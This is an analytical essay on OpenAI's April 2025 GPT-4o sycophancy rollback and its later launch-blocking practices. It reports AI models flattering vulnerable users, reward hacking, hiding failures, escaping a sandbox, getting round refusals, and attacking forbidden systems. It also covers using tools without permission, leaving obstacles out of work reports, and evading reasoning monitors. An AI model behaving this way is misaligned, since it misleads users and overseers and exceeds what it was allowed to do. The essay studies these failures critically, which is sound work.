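OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, even though some of its own testers disliked how the new version behaved. It had more warning than Google, which seems to have launched AI Overviews without noticing that the feature would treat jokes as fact.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI did little to announce the update because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle. Its release notes for 25 April listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, changes to when ChatGPT saves memories about a user, and a "more proactive" way of responding. Sam Altman posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch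 with reality* in The New York Times.

Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". Willison quotes ChatGPT's reply, which called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's instincts. When another user pointed out that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, it answered that noticing this showed unusual self-awareness, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

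Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap, replacing an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the trouble, although Willison had at first believed it had after comparing leaked copies of the two prompts. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt since well before the trouble began. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began rolling the model back to an earlier version, which took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

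### Why the flattery was dangerous

OpenAI acknowledged that the update also encouraged users' anger, negative emotions and impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the worse examples. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them.

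Some of these users were testing the model, but it could have given the same praise to someone who really had stopped taking medication. Willison told Fortune (2025) that it was like having "a digital yes-man available 24/7", and that people might base major decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good. People learn to discount praise from a friend who praises everything, but ChatGPT users have less chance to do so because they see only their own conversations and cannot tell that the model praises everyone else's plans too.

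Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update can't explain most of this, since it was live for only about four days and the reporters describe a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. Some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot, but the cases are still a good reason to treat excessive agreement as a safety problem.

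### How users' ratings can teach a model to flatter

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, better memory and fresher data. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

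An illustrative example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training gives user feedback a weight of *w* and the main signal a weight of 1 − *w*, the total scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

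The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.2, or when *w* exceeds 2/7 (about 29%). Suppose engineers are testing two changes, each of which moves 15% of the weight to whatever pleases users. With either change alone, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.645. With both, the weight is 30% and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, so engineers who tested the changes only separately would have missed the problem.

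A lead of 0.01 is tiny, but losing the earlier gap matters a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when training pushes a model towards high-scoring answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version of training, with only two possible answers,

odds of flattery after = odds before × e^(β × (flattering score − frank score)),

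where β is a number for how hard the training pushes. Take a model that flatters 20% of the time, and set β at 20. With 15% of the weight on user feedback, training cuts the flattery to about 4%. With 30%, it rises slightly, to 23%, and with 50% it reaches 83%. The main signal in this example was suppressing a habit that the model already had, so OpenAI's phrase about holding sycophancy in check may be quite literal.

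Shapira and colleagues also examined existing reward models, which learn from people's choices how to score answers. They used factual questions where the user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and decreased on the others.

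In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human choices. In the collection with the strongest effect, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate because the user was right, so the results don't simply show that people like flattery.

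The exceptions are more worrying for OpenAI. One collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on competing answers. When a user there made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. In a collection from recruited annotators in five countries, the gap slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. ChatGPT's ratings probably resemble the Arena votes more closely, because the person who clicks thumbs-up is usually the one the model has just flattered. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they did not test this.

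Users' saved memories may also have contributed. OpenAI said it had seen them make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar effect on 14 models and found that placing a synthetic user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, the largest effect they measured in deployment.

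### A similar experiment at Meta

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, but Meta has done so for a similar experiment on its own chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Users of the chatbot can give an answer a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, but they do so for only about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a program to predict which answers would get one and used its prediction as a reward signal, alongside signals for helpfulness and safety, whose weights were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

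| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more "positive and bubbly" as the weight increased. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and said "bye" again when the user kept typing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model finds an easy way to score well that has little to do with what the developer wanted.

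OpenAI's update seems to have gone wrong in the opposite direction, since its testers thought it was too eager to keep users talking. So even a developer that expects trouble can't easily predict which bad habit a feedback signal will produce. Researchers at Meta compared several weights and judged the middle one to be a healthy balance.

### What the tests measured

The update to GPT-4o passed three kinds of formal test before it reached everyone.

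OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none tested for sycophancy. This omission is hard to excuse. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already said they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to test sets that anyone can download. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on its own test but had not finished it.

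In a common test for sycophancy, the tester asks a factual question neutrally, then asks it again with a hint that the user believes a wrong answer, and counts how often the model abandons the right one. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company definitely should have tested for sycophancy, but he also wondered what the tests would have shown.

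His doubt is reasonable, because the April update became notorious for praising people's plans and feelings, which a test made of trivia questions could have missed. A better test would include bad business plans and reckless decisions, with graders to judge whether the praise was deserved. OpenAI would also have needed to compare the update with a model that wasn't sycophantic. The previous version of GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic, so the update might have looked only a little worse.

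The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for misuse by malicious users, and in the worst conversations with this update the user was the person at risk. The questions about suicide and health might not have caught the problem either, because a model that answers questions about a drug accurately might still congratulate someone who announces that they have thrown away their pills.

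The A/B test was misleading because its results favored the launch. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety with users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version the company called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, OpenAI considered the rate at which people returned an important measure of success.

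The problem with this result is that the company had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it by the same kind of ratings. If training teaches a model to earn approval by flattering people, counting approvals will make the flattery look like an improvement. In Meta's experiment, a program's predictions of Love reactions correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with how often real users gave them across ten earlier models. The program was good at forecasting popularity, but a company that launched whichever version got the most Love reactions would have chosen the one whose helpfulness had fallen by 16%.

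Frequent use is also a doubtful measure. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that began in the autumn of 2024, OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it gave OpenAI a reason not to assume that daily users are better off.

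One likely reason the A/B testers liked a version that the public mocked within hours is that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are not typical. Another is that the testers judged answers privately. Praise that seems to be about you is much less pleasant after you have seen a screenshot of the same model praising a café for soggy cereal. A rating button also gives people no way to explain that they enjoyed an answer but didn't trust it. OpenAI later hoped to address this partly by having volunteers give direct feedback before a launch.

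### The objection before launch

Testers noticed a problem that the measurements had not shown, and warned that the model felt slightly "off". The warning sounds vague in OpenAI's account of 2 May, which says that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

The warning looks more specific in the New York Times investigation published in November 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told them that HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

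This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's version. Perhaps the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results, or the team described the problem there without using the word "sycophancy". OpenAI did admit that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous and spoke months later, after the launch's outcome was known, so they may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Even so, several employees gave similar accounts, and the detail about the channel is specific enough that OpenAI could have denied it if it were false.

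The two accounts also order the checks differently. OpenAI describes the A/B test as the last step in its process, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the team's check after the A/B results. If they are right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test.

OpenAI's formal tests failed to detect the flattery, which is fairly easy to fix by writing the missing test. The company's failure to act on the warning is harder to fix, because the managers had the relevant information and gave it less weight than users' reactions. They could do the same with a poor score on a new sycophancy test unless the rules stopped them.

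Managers had some reason to launch the update, since several tests had gone well and staff had no way to measure the testers' feeling that something was wrong. Experienced testers probably have misgivings about many updates, most of which turn out fine, and a company that deferred to every misgiving would release very little. But hands-on testing is supposed to catch faults that no other test covers, and it can't do that if managers overrule the testers whenever the other results look good. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that concerns of this kind would be able to stop a release.

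An even earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to senior staff and asked them to investigate, whereas Microsoft had not followed up a similar warning from India, posted on a support forum in 2022. OpenAI still launched the update the following month without testing for the behaviour.

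### How OpenAI's explanation changed

OpenAI published two explanations within a few days. In the first, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It didn't mention its testers' doubts or discuss why its checks had failed. In the second, on 2 May, it described its review process and admitted overruling the testers. Willison called the first post "relatively thin" and was delighted by the second.

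| | OpenAI's first post | OpenAI's second post | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal | Too much weight on conversations that users liked |
| Test results | No details | Good, but with no test for sycophancy | Good; users returned to HH more often |
| Warnings before launch | No details | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | The Model Behavior team objected and discussed sycophancy on Slack |
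| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced behavior" | The previous one | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

The second post is better in almost every respect, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it so soon. From the first post alone, an outsider would have concluded that the company needed to collect better feedback. The second showed that the launch decision was also at fault.

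The posts leave it unclear how OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before this update. In the first, OpenAI described training on them as part of how it normally shapes a model, but in the second, it said that the update had "introduced" an additional reward signal based on them. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. It may have used them less directly in the past.

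Georgetown Law lists questions that both posts left unanswered, including who authorised the release and what score would have counted as a failure. By the end of July 2025, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users that the rollback had given them a more balanced model. It had released the restored version, GG, in late March and described it in the release notes as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the restored version as one from November 2024, but GG fits better with OpenAI's statement that it had returned to the previous version.

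GG was also too flattering, though less so than HH. After the launch of HH, Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to return to a version before GG because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's checks had therefore passed two sycophantic versions in a row, and OpenAI withdrew only the more obvious one in response to public outcry. GG's flattery bothered Altman but was too mild for users to share screenshots of it widely on social media. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

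## Behaviour as a reason to block a launch at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot flatter users, because managers trusted good A/B test results more than their own testers' doubts. OpenAI admitted this mistake in a post on 2 May and promised to treat a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch. The promise was specific enough to compare with the company's actions over the next 19 months.

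### The promises of May 2025

OpenAI conceded that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of safety risks. The table compares its earlier practice with what it promised.

| Part of the process | Before | Promised on 2 May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination and deception | OpenAI mostly tracked them over time | Either can block a launch |
| Reliability and personality | OpenAI reviewed them less formally than safety risks | Either can block a launch |
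| Testers' impressions | Managers could set them aside if A/B results were good | They can block a launch even if A/B results are good |
| Sycophancy | No launch test | Tests for it join the release process |
| Approval | No formal approval of behaviour | Explicit approval of behaviour at every launch |
| Small updates | Thin release notes and sometimes no announcement | An announcement that includes known limitations |

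Some of these changes used research OpenAI was already doing. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots and how models mirror their users, but the company had not made those studies part of its release process.

### When a tester's doubt should outweigh a good A/B result

OpenAI has promised to block a launch on testers' impressions even when the A/B results look good. Whether this makes sense depends partly on how often the updates testers object to are faulty. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they object to 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an update they object to has about a 31% chance of being faulty.

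Now suppose the update also does well in an A/B test. If 90% of sound updates do well but only 45% of faulty ones do, the good result lowers the chance of a fault from 31% to 18%. But people may like a flattering model as much as a sound one. If 90% of flattering updates also do well, the result is no evidence against flattery, and the chance stays at 31%. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025.

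If *p* is the chance of a fault, a company should hold the update back when

p × (harm from releasing a faulty update) > (1 − p) × (cost of delaying a sound one).

If 31% of blocked updates are faulty, blocking is justified when releasing a faulty update is more than 2.25 times as bad as delaying a sound one. That is probably true for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But the company would delay 18 sound updates for every 8 faulty ones it stopped, and staff would see the disruption from each delay much more clearly than the harm they had avoided. This makes such a rule much harder to keep a year after a scandal than to adopt just after one.

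### What the promises leave open

OpenAI promised to "formally consider" behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, but a manager could do that and still launch. It also made a firmer commitment to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, but did not specify how bad either had to be.

The obvious threshold, that a new model must not be much worse than the last one, lets small declines add up. If each update may be 5% more sycophantic than the one before, ten updates could make the chatbot 63% more sycophantic without any of them crossing the threshold.

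OpenAI did not name the person or group that approves a model's behaviour, or explain whether anyone can overrule them. This matters because the managers who launched the April update knew about the testers' objection. If the same managers still make the final decision, the new rule depends on their willingness to apply it.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches. A card includes the released model's scores but seldom includes the score that would have stopped the release. OpenAI normally publishes no card for a model it never releases.

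### The sycophancy scores for GPT-5

Three months after the promise, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores for the models replacing GPT-4o. GPT-5 combined gpt-5-main, a fast model, with gpt-5-thinking, a slower one that reasons before it answers.

OpenAI scored how sycophantic the models' responses were in conversations representative of real use, and used the score as a reward signal in training. It also ran an offline evaluation with messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad answer, and it measured sycophancy in a random sample of gpt-5-main's answers from early A/B tests.

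| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | Baseline |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | No figure |

OpenAI added its offline test for flattery after April. It also changed its A/B test to check answers for flattery as well as whether people liked them. For gpt-5-main, the offline score fell by 64% and the live results fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the fixed messages used offline were a reasonable guide to ordinary use.

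The weakness is that OpenAI trained the models to do well on the same kind of score it then used to judge them. It had made a similar mistake with thumbs-up ratings in April. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing. The essay considers subtler flattery a large short-term improvement on GPT-4o's blatant flattery, but expects the approach to fail in the long term. The live measurement only partly addresses this concern, because OpenAI does not explain how it graded the live answers. If the same automated grader scored both the test answers and the live ones, it would miss the same subtle flattery in both.

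OpenAI could also have run the new test on the update it withdrew in April. The card compares GPT-5 only with the latest GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the test would have caught the failure that led OpenAI to create it. A poor score for the April update would have been better evidence for the new process than a good score for GPT-5. The card mentions no threshold, and a score for the April update would also have suggested where to set one.

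### Scores for hallucination and deception

The GPT-5 card also covers two other faults on the May list. To measure hallucination, OpenAI gave the models prompts typical of real ChatGPT use and had another model with web access check the claims in their answers. The share of claims with errors was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. People who checked the same claims agreed with the automated checker 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the checker tended to catch more errors than the people.

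To test for deception, OpenAI gave models tasks they could not complete and counted how often they hid the failure. In one test, it removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Its older reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. The rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking when web-browsing tools were broken, and 47% and 17% on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting it could not do them.

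OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite a deception rate of 17% on coding tasks. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI chose difficult cases and the old model was much worse. But the card also reports that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for two kinds of disallowed content, threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative material. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual material and judged the violations low in severity, and the company promised improvements in both categories.

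In May, OpenAI described its safety evaluations as blocking, but even in these, its most formal tests, a lower score does not automatically stop a launch. Someone decides whether the drop is serious. "Launch-blocking" therefore seems to mean that a fault can be enough to stop a launch if someone judges it serious.

### Testing for emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI launched GPT-5 before it had finished developing the tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that became standard in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that staff developed these tests by writing detailed guides to good and bad responses and reviewing the guides with outside experts. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating answers from different models.

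Emotional reliance is hard to define because people can reasonably enjoy talking to a chatbot. OpenAI looks for signs that someone has become attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. It estimated that about 0.15% of users showed possible signs of this in a given week, which would be 750,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly that spring. The estimate is rough because when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people without it than with it.

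OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with an update from 3 October. The table also includes clinicians' judgements of how the new model's answers compared with GPT-4o's.

| Area | Acceptable answers, August model | Acceptable answers, October model | Clinicians' count of undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 27% | 93% | 39% fewer |
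| Emotional reliance | 51% | 98% | 42% fewer |

The automated scores exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models were not giving ideal answers, so those models were bound to do badly. If two models each failed on 10% of all prompts, but on different ones, a test containing only the first model's failures would score the first model at 0% and the second at 100%, although they are equally good. The clinicians' ratings are probably a better guide, despite the different baseline, and they show a substantial but much smaller gain, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

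OpenAI did not have these tests when it launched GPT-5 in August, and ran them on the model afterwards. GPT-5 had therefore passed a launch review that tested for sycophancy but not for how the model responded to people showing signs of delusion, for whom agreement could be most dangerous. OpenAI took almost six months from the May post to turn its research on emotional reliance into a standard test.

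The October update also raised the hallucination rate from 49% to 52% on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions that Oumi used to test Google's summaries. Hallucination was on the list of possible reasons to block a launch, but OpenAI released the update anyway. This was surely the right decision, because better answers to people in crisis matter more than a slightly worse score on trivia. A rule that lists several reasons to block a launch therefore needs some way to weigh them against each other.

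### How the 2026 system cards report these faults

By September 2026, OpenAI had improved how it tested long conversations. Earlier tests graded only the last answer in a fixed conversation, so they could miss a model that gradually began encouraging someone's delusion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a second model plays a difficult user and responds to what the tested model writes, and every answer is graded. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

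The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so it can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If 99% of messages comply and failures occur independently, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 40% chance of containing at least one violation. The share of conversations without any violation would be a more informative measure of the risk to a vulnerable person.

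OpenAI now uses users' complaints to test its models for hallucination before release. It takes past conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test can include errors that never drew public attention.

OpenAI reports less about sycophancy than it did in 2025. The GPT-6 Astra card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment (whether a model acts as its developer and users intend) give no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the test privately. It may also have decided that the test no longer distinguishes between good models, a reason the card gives for dropping some older tests of resistance to malicious instructions. But outsiders can't check whether GPT-6 Astra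 flatters people more or less than GPT-5 did, even though flattery led to the new rules.

### Whether OpenAI announced its changes

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. That September, users complained that ChatGPT was switching them to a different model without announcing it. In an October post, OpenAI listed rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones among its recent measures.

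There is a good case for the switch itself, because a model that responds better than GPT-4o to someone showing signs of psychosis may prevent serious harm. But a person who chose one model and received answers from another would notice a sudden change in personality, which is the kind of change OpenAI had promised to explain. The company could argue that it had only changed which model answered and had not updated any model, but that would meet the wording of the promise without serving its purpose.

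The same gap exists within GPT-5. An automatic router sends each question to the fast or the reasoning model, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include which responses people prefer and when they switch models. Users' experience can therefore change gradually without a new model, a launch date or a launch review. User preference was also one of the signals that helped produce the April failure. A router can only choose between existing models, so it has less power to cause flattery than a reward signal does, but it could learn to favour the more agreeable model.

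OpenAI has given users far more information about major releases than they had about the April 2025 update. It published the scores for the October update 24 days after deploying it, including the worse result for hallucination. In the GPT-6 Astra card's change log, OpenAI disclosed that it had run some health tests with the wrong settings and corrected the scores 19 days after launch. It also expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests.

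### New blocking tests after a security incident

OpenAI created its most explicit rule about behaviour in the summer of 2026, in response to an internal cybersecurity test in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and accessed outside systems. The company calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a firm that hosts AI models and data. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety.

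In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the incident and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. Under the new rules, if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

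OpenAI also introduced what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This goes further than the May 2025 promise, which covered releases to users. A model that fails the evaluation cannot go into general use even among OpenAI's employees.

The GPT-6 Astra card describes several new alignment tests, though it does not specify which can block a model. Some test how a model responds to a barrier. In one, a second model has just refused to let the tested model run a risky command, and the tested model should stop or find a safer method. In another, testers give the model an extremely hard hacking exercise and plant a second copy of the answer in a system it has no permission to attack. The table shows how often the models misbehaved. In the first three tests, they used maximum reasoning effort.

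| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get round the second model's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the forbidden system to get the answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. This avoids the main weakness of the sycophancy score. Astra also misrepresented its coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

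The UK government's AI Security Institute also found problems when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went outside the exercise, for example by submitting malicious code to a simulated software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, so the institute was unsure how it would behave in a real one.

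OpenAI released Astra with these results in the card. The company evidently does not require a model to be free of unauthorised behaviour, and the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol probably counted strongly in Astra's favour.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. Gangwar thought the company could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation the day before the conference, and OpenAI confirmed it.

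Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI blocked the launch because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model used outside tools and services without asking permission, and gave misleading accounts of what it had or had not done. According to Ray, Jain also said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe while staff used them internally, as well as after release.

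These faults were closely related to what made the model useful. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying after an error will finish more work, but it will also be more likely to find a way round an error message meant to stop it. If OpenAI had measured only how many tasks the model finished, the persistence would have counted as an improvement, just as flattery did when the company looked at user ratings.

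Beaumont's report for the Associated Press calls the decision a delay, while most others call it a cancellation. OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have been a corrected version of GPT-6.1 or a separate model. Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of how a model behaved, which it had failed to do in April 2025.

### How much credit the 2025 promise deserves

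OpenAI's May 2025 list of reasons to block a launch included deception, and misleading reports about completed work are a form of deception. OpenAI was testing for such reports by August 2025. The GPT-5 tests with broken browsing tools and impossible coding tasks closely resemble tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, so at least part of this approach predates the Hugging Face incident. A safety team can also object to a launch more easily when its company has publicly promised to take such objections seriously.

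But the GPT-5 card attributes the deception tests to the behaviour of o3, which sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or tasks it had finished, and does not link them to the sycophancy affair. OpenAI would probably have developed these tests even if GPT-4o had not been sycophantic.

The 2025 promise covers going beyond an authorised task even less directly. The May list names hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. Unauthorised actions could count as a failure of reliability, but OpenAI was writing about a chatbot that gave bad advice, while GPT-6.1's faults were those of an agent that could act on other people's systems. Such faults are most directly covered by the blocking alignment evaluation, which OpenAI introduced after the security incident.

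The company was also under unusual pressure that September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of their sandboxes. Sam Altman had told staff he might try to arrange a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation, and releasing a more deceptive model than the last one would have been awkward. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so postponing a launch may have been less harmful to the company than usual.

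The 2025 promise therefore deserves only a small part of the credit. It probably helped to establish that behaviour could be a reason to block a launch, but the events of the summer gave OpenAI more relevant tests and a much stronger motive. Those events also differed from the public failures of earlier chatbots. The model that escaped was unreleased, and OpenAI learned from its own testing, which had gone badly wrong, rather than from users.

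The cancellation also leaves the boldest part of the promise untested. Jain could point to two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 had done worse, but in April 2025 testers had only a feeling that something was off, and the measurements were good. There is no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch because of such a feeling when the measurements were good. The company may have done so privately, since it would have little reason to announce that it had rejected one of several candidate updates.

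OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin to use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. The headings cover escape, misuse and incident response but not personality, so OpenAI seems to have shifted the attention it paid to ChatGPT's manner in 2025 to more dangerous faults.

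### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with a weakness similar to one of GPT-6.1's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarises OpenAI as finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. For example, a programmer who asked it to fix a bug might receive a confident report that leaves out a test it could not run. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this weakness.

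OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its actions less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of its reporting. GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have considered leaving out an obstacle less serious than misrepresenting an action. GPT-6.2 also performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its work as an agent, whereas GPT-6.1 had done worse at staying within its task. These are plausible reasons to treat the two models differently, but without a published threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it applied the same standard to both.

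Mowshowitz thought that similar scores were a bad sign. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reliable, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. If models recognise tests more easily as they become more capable, their behaviour may get worse while their scores stay the same.

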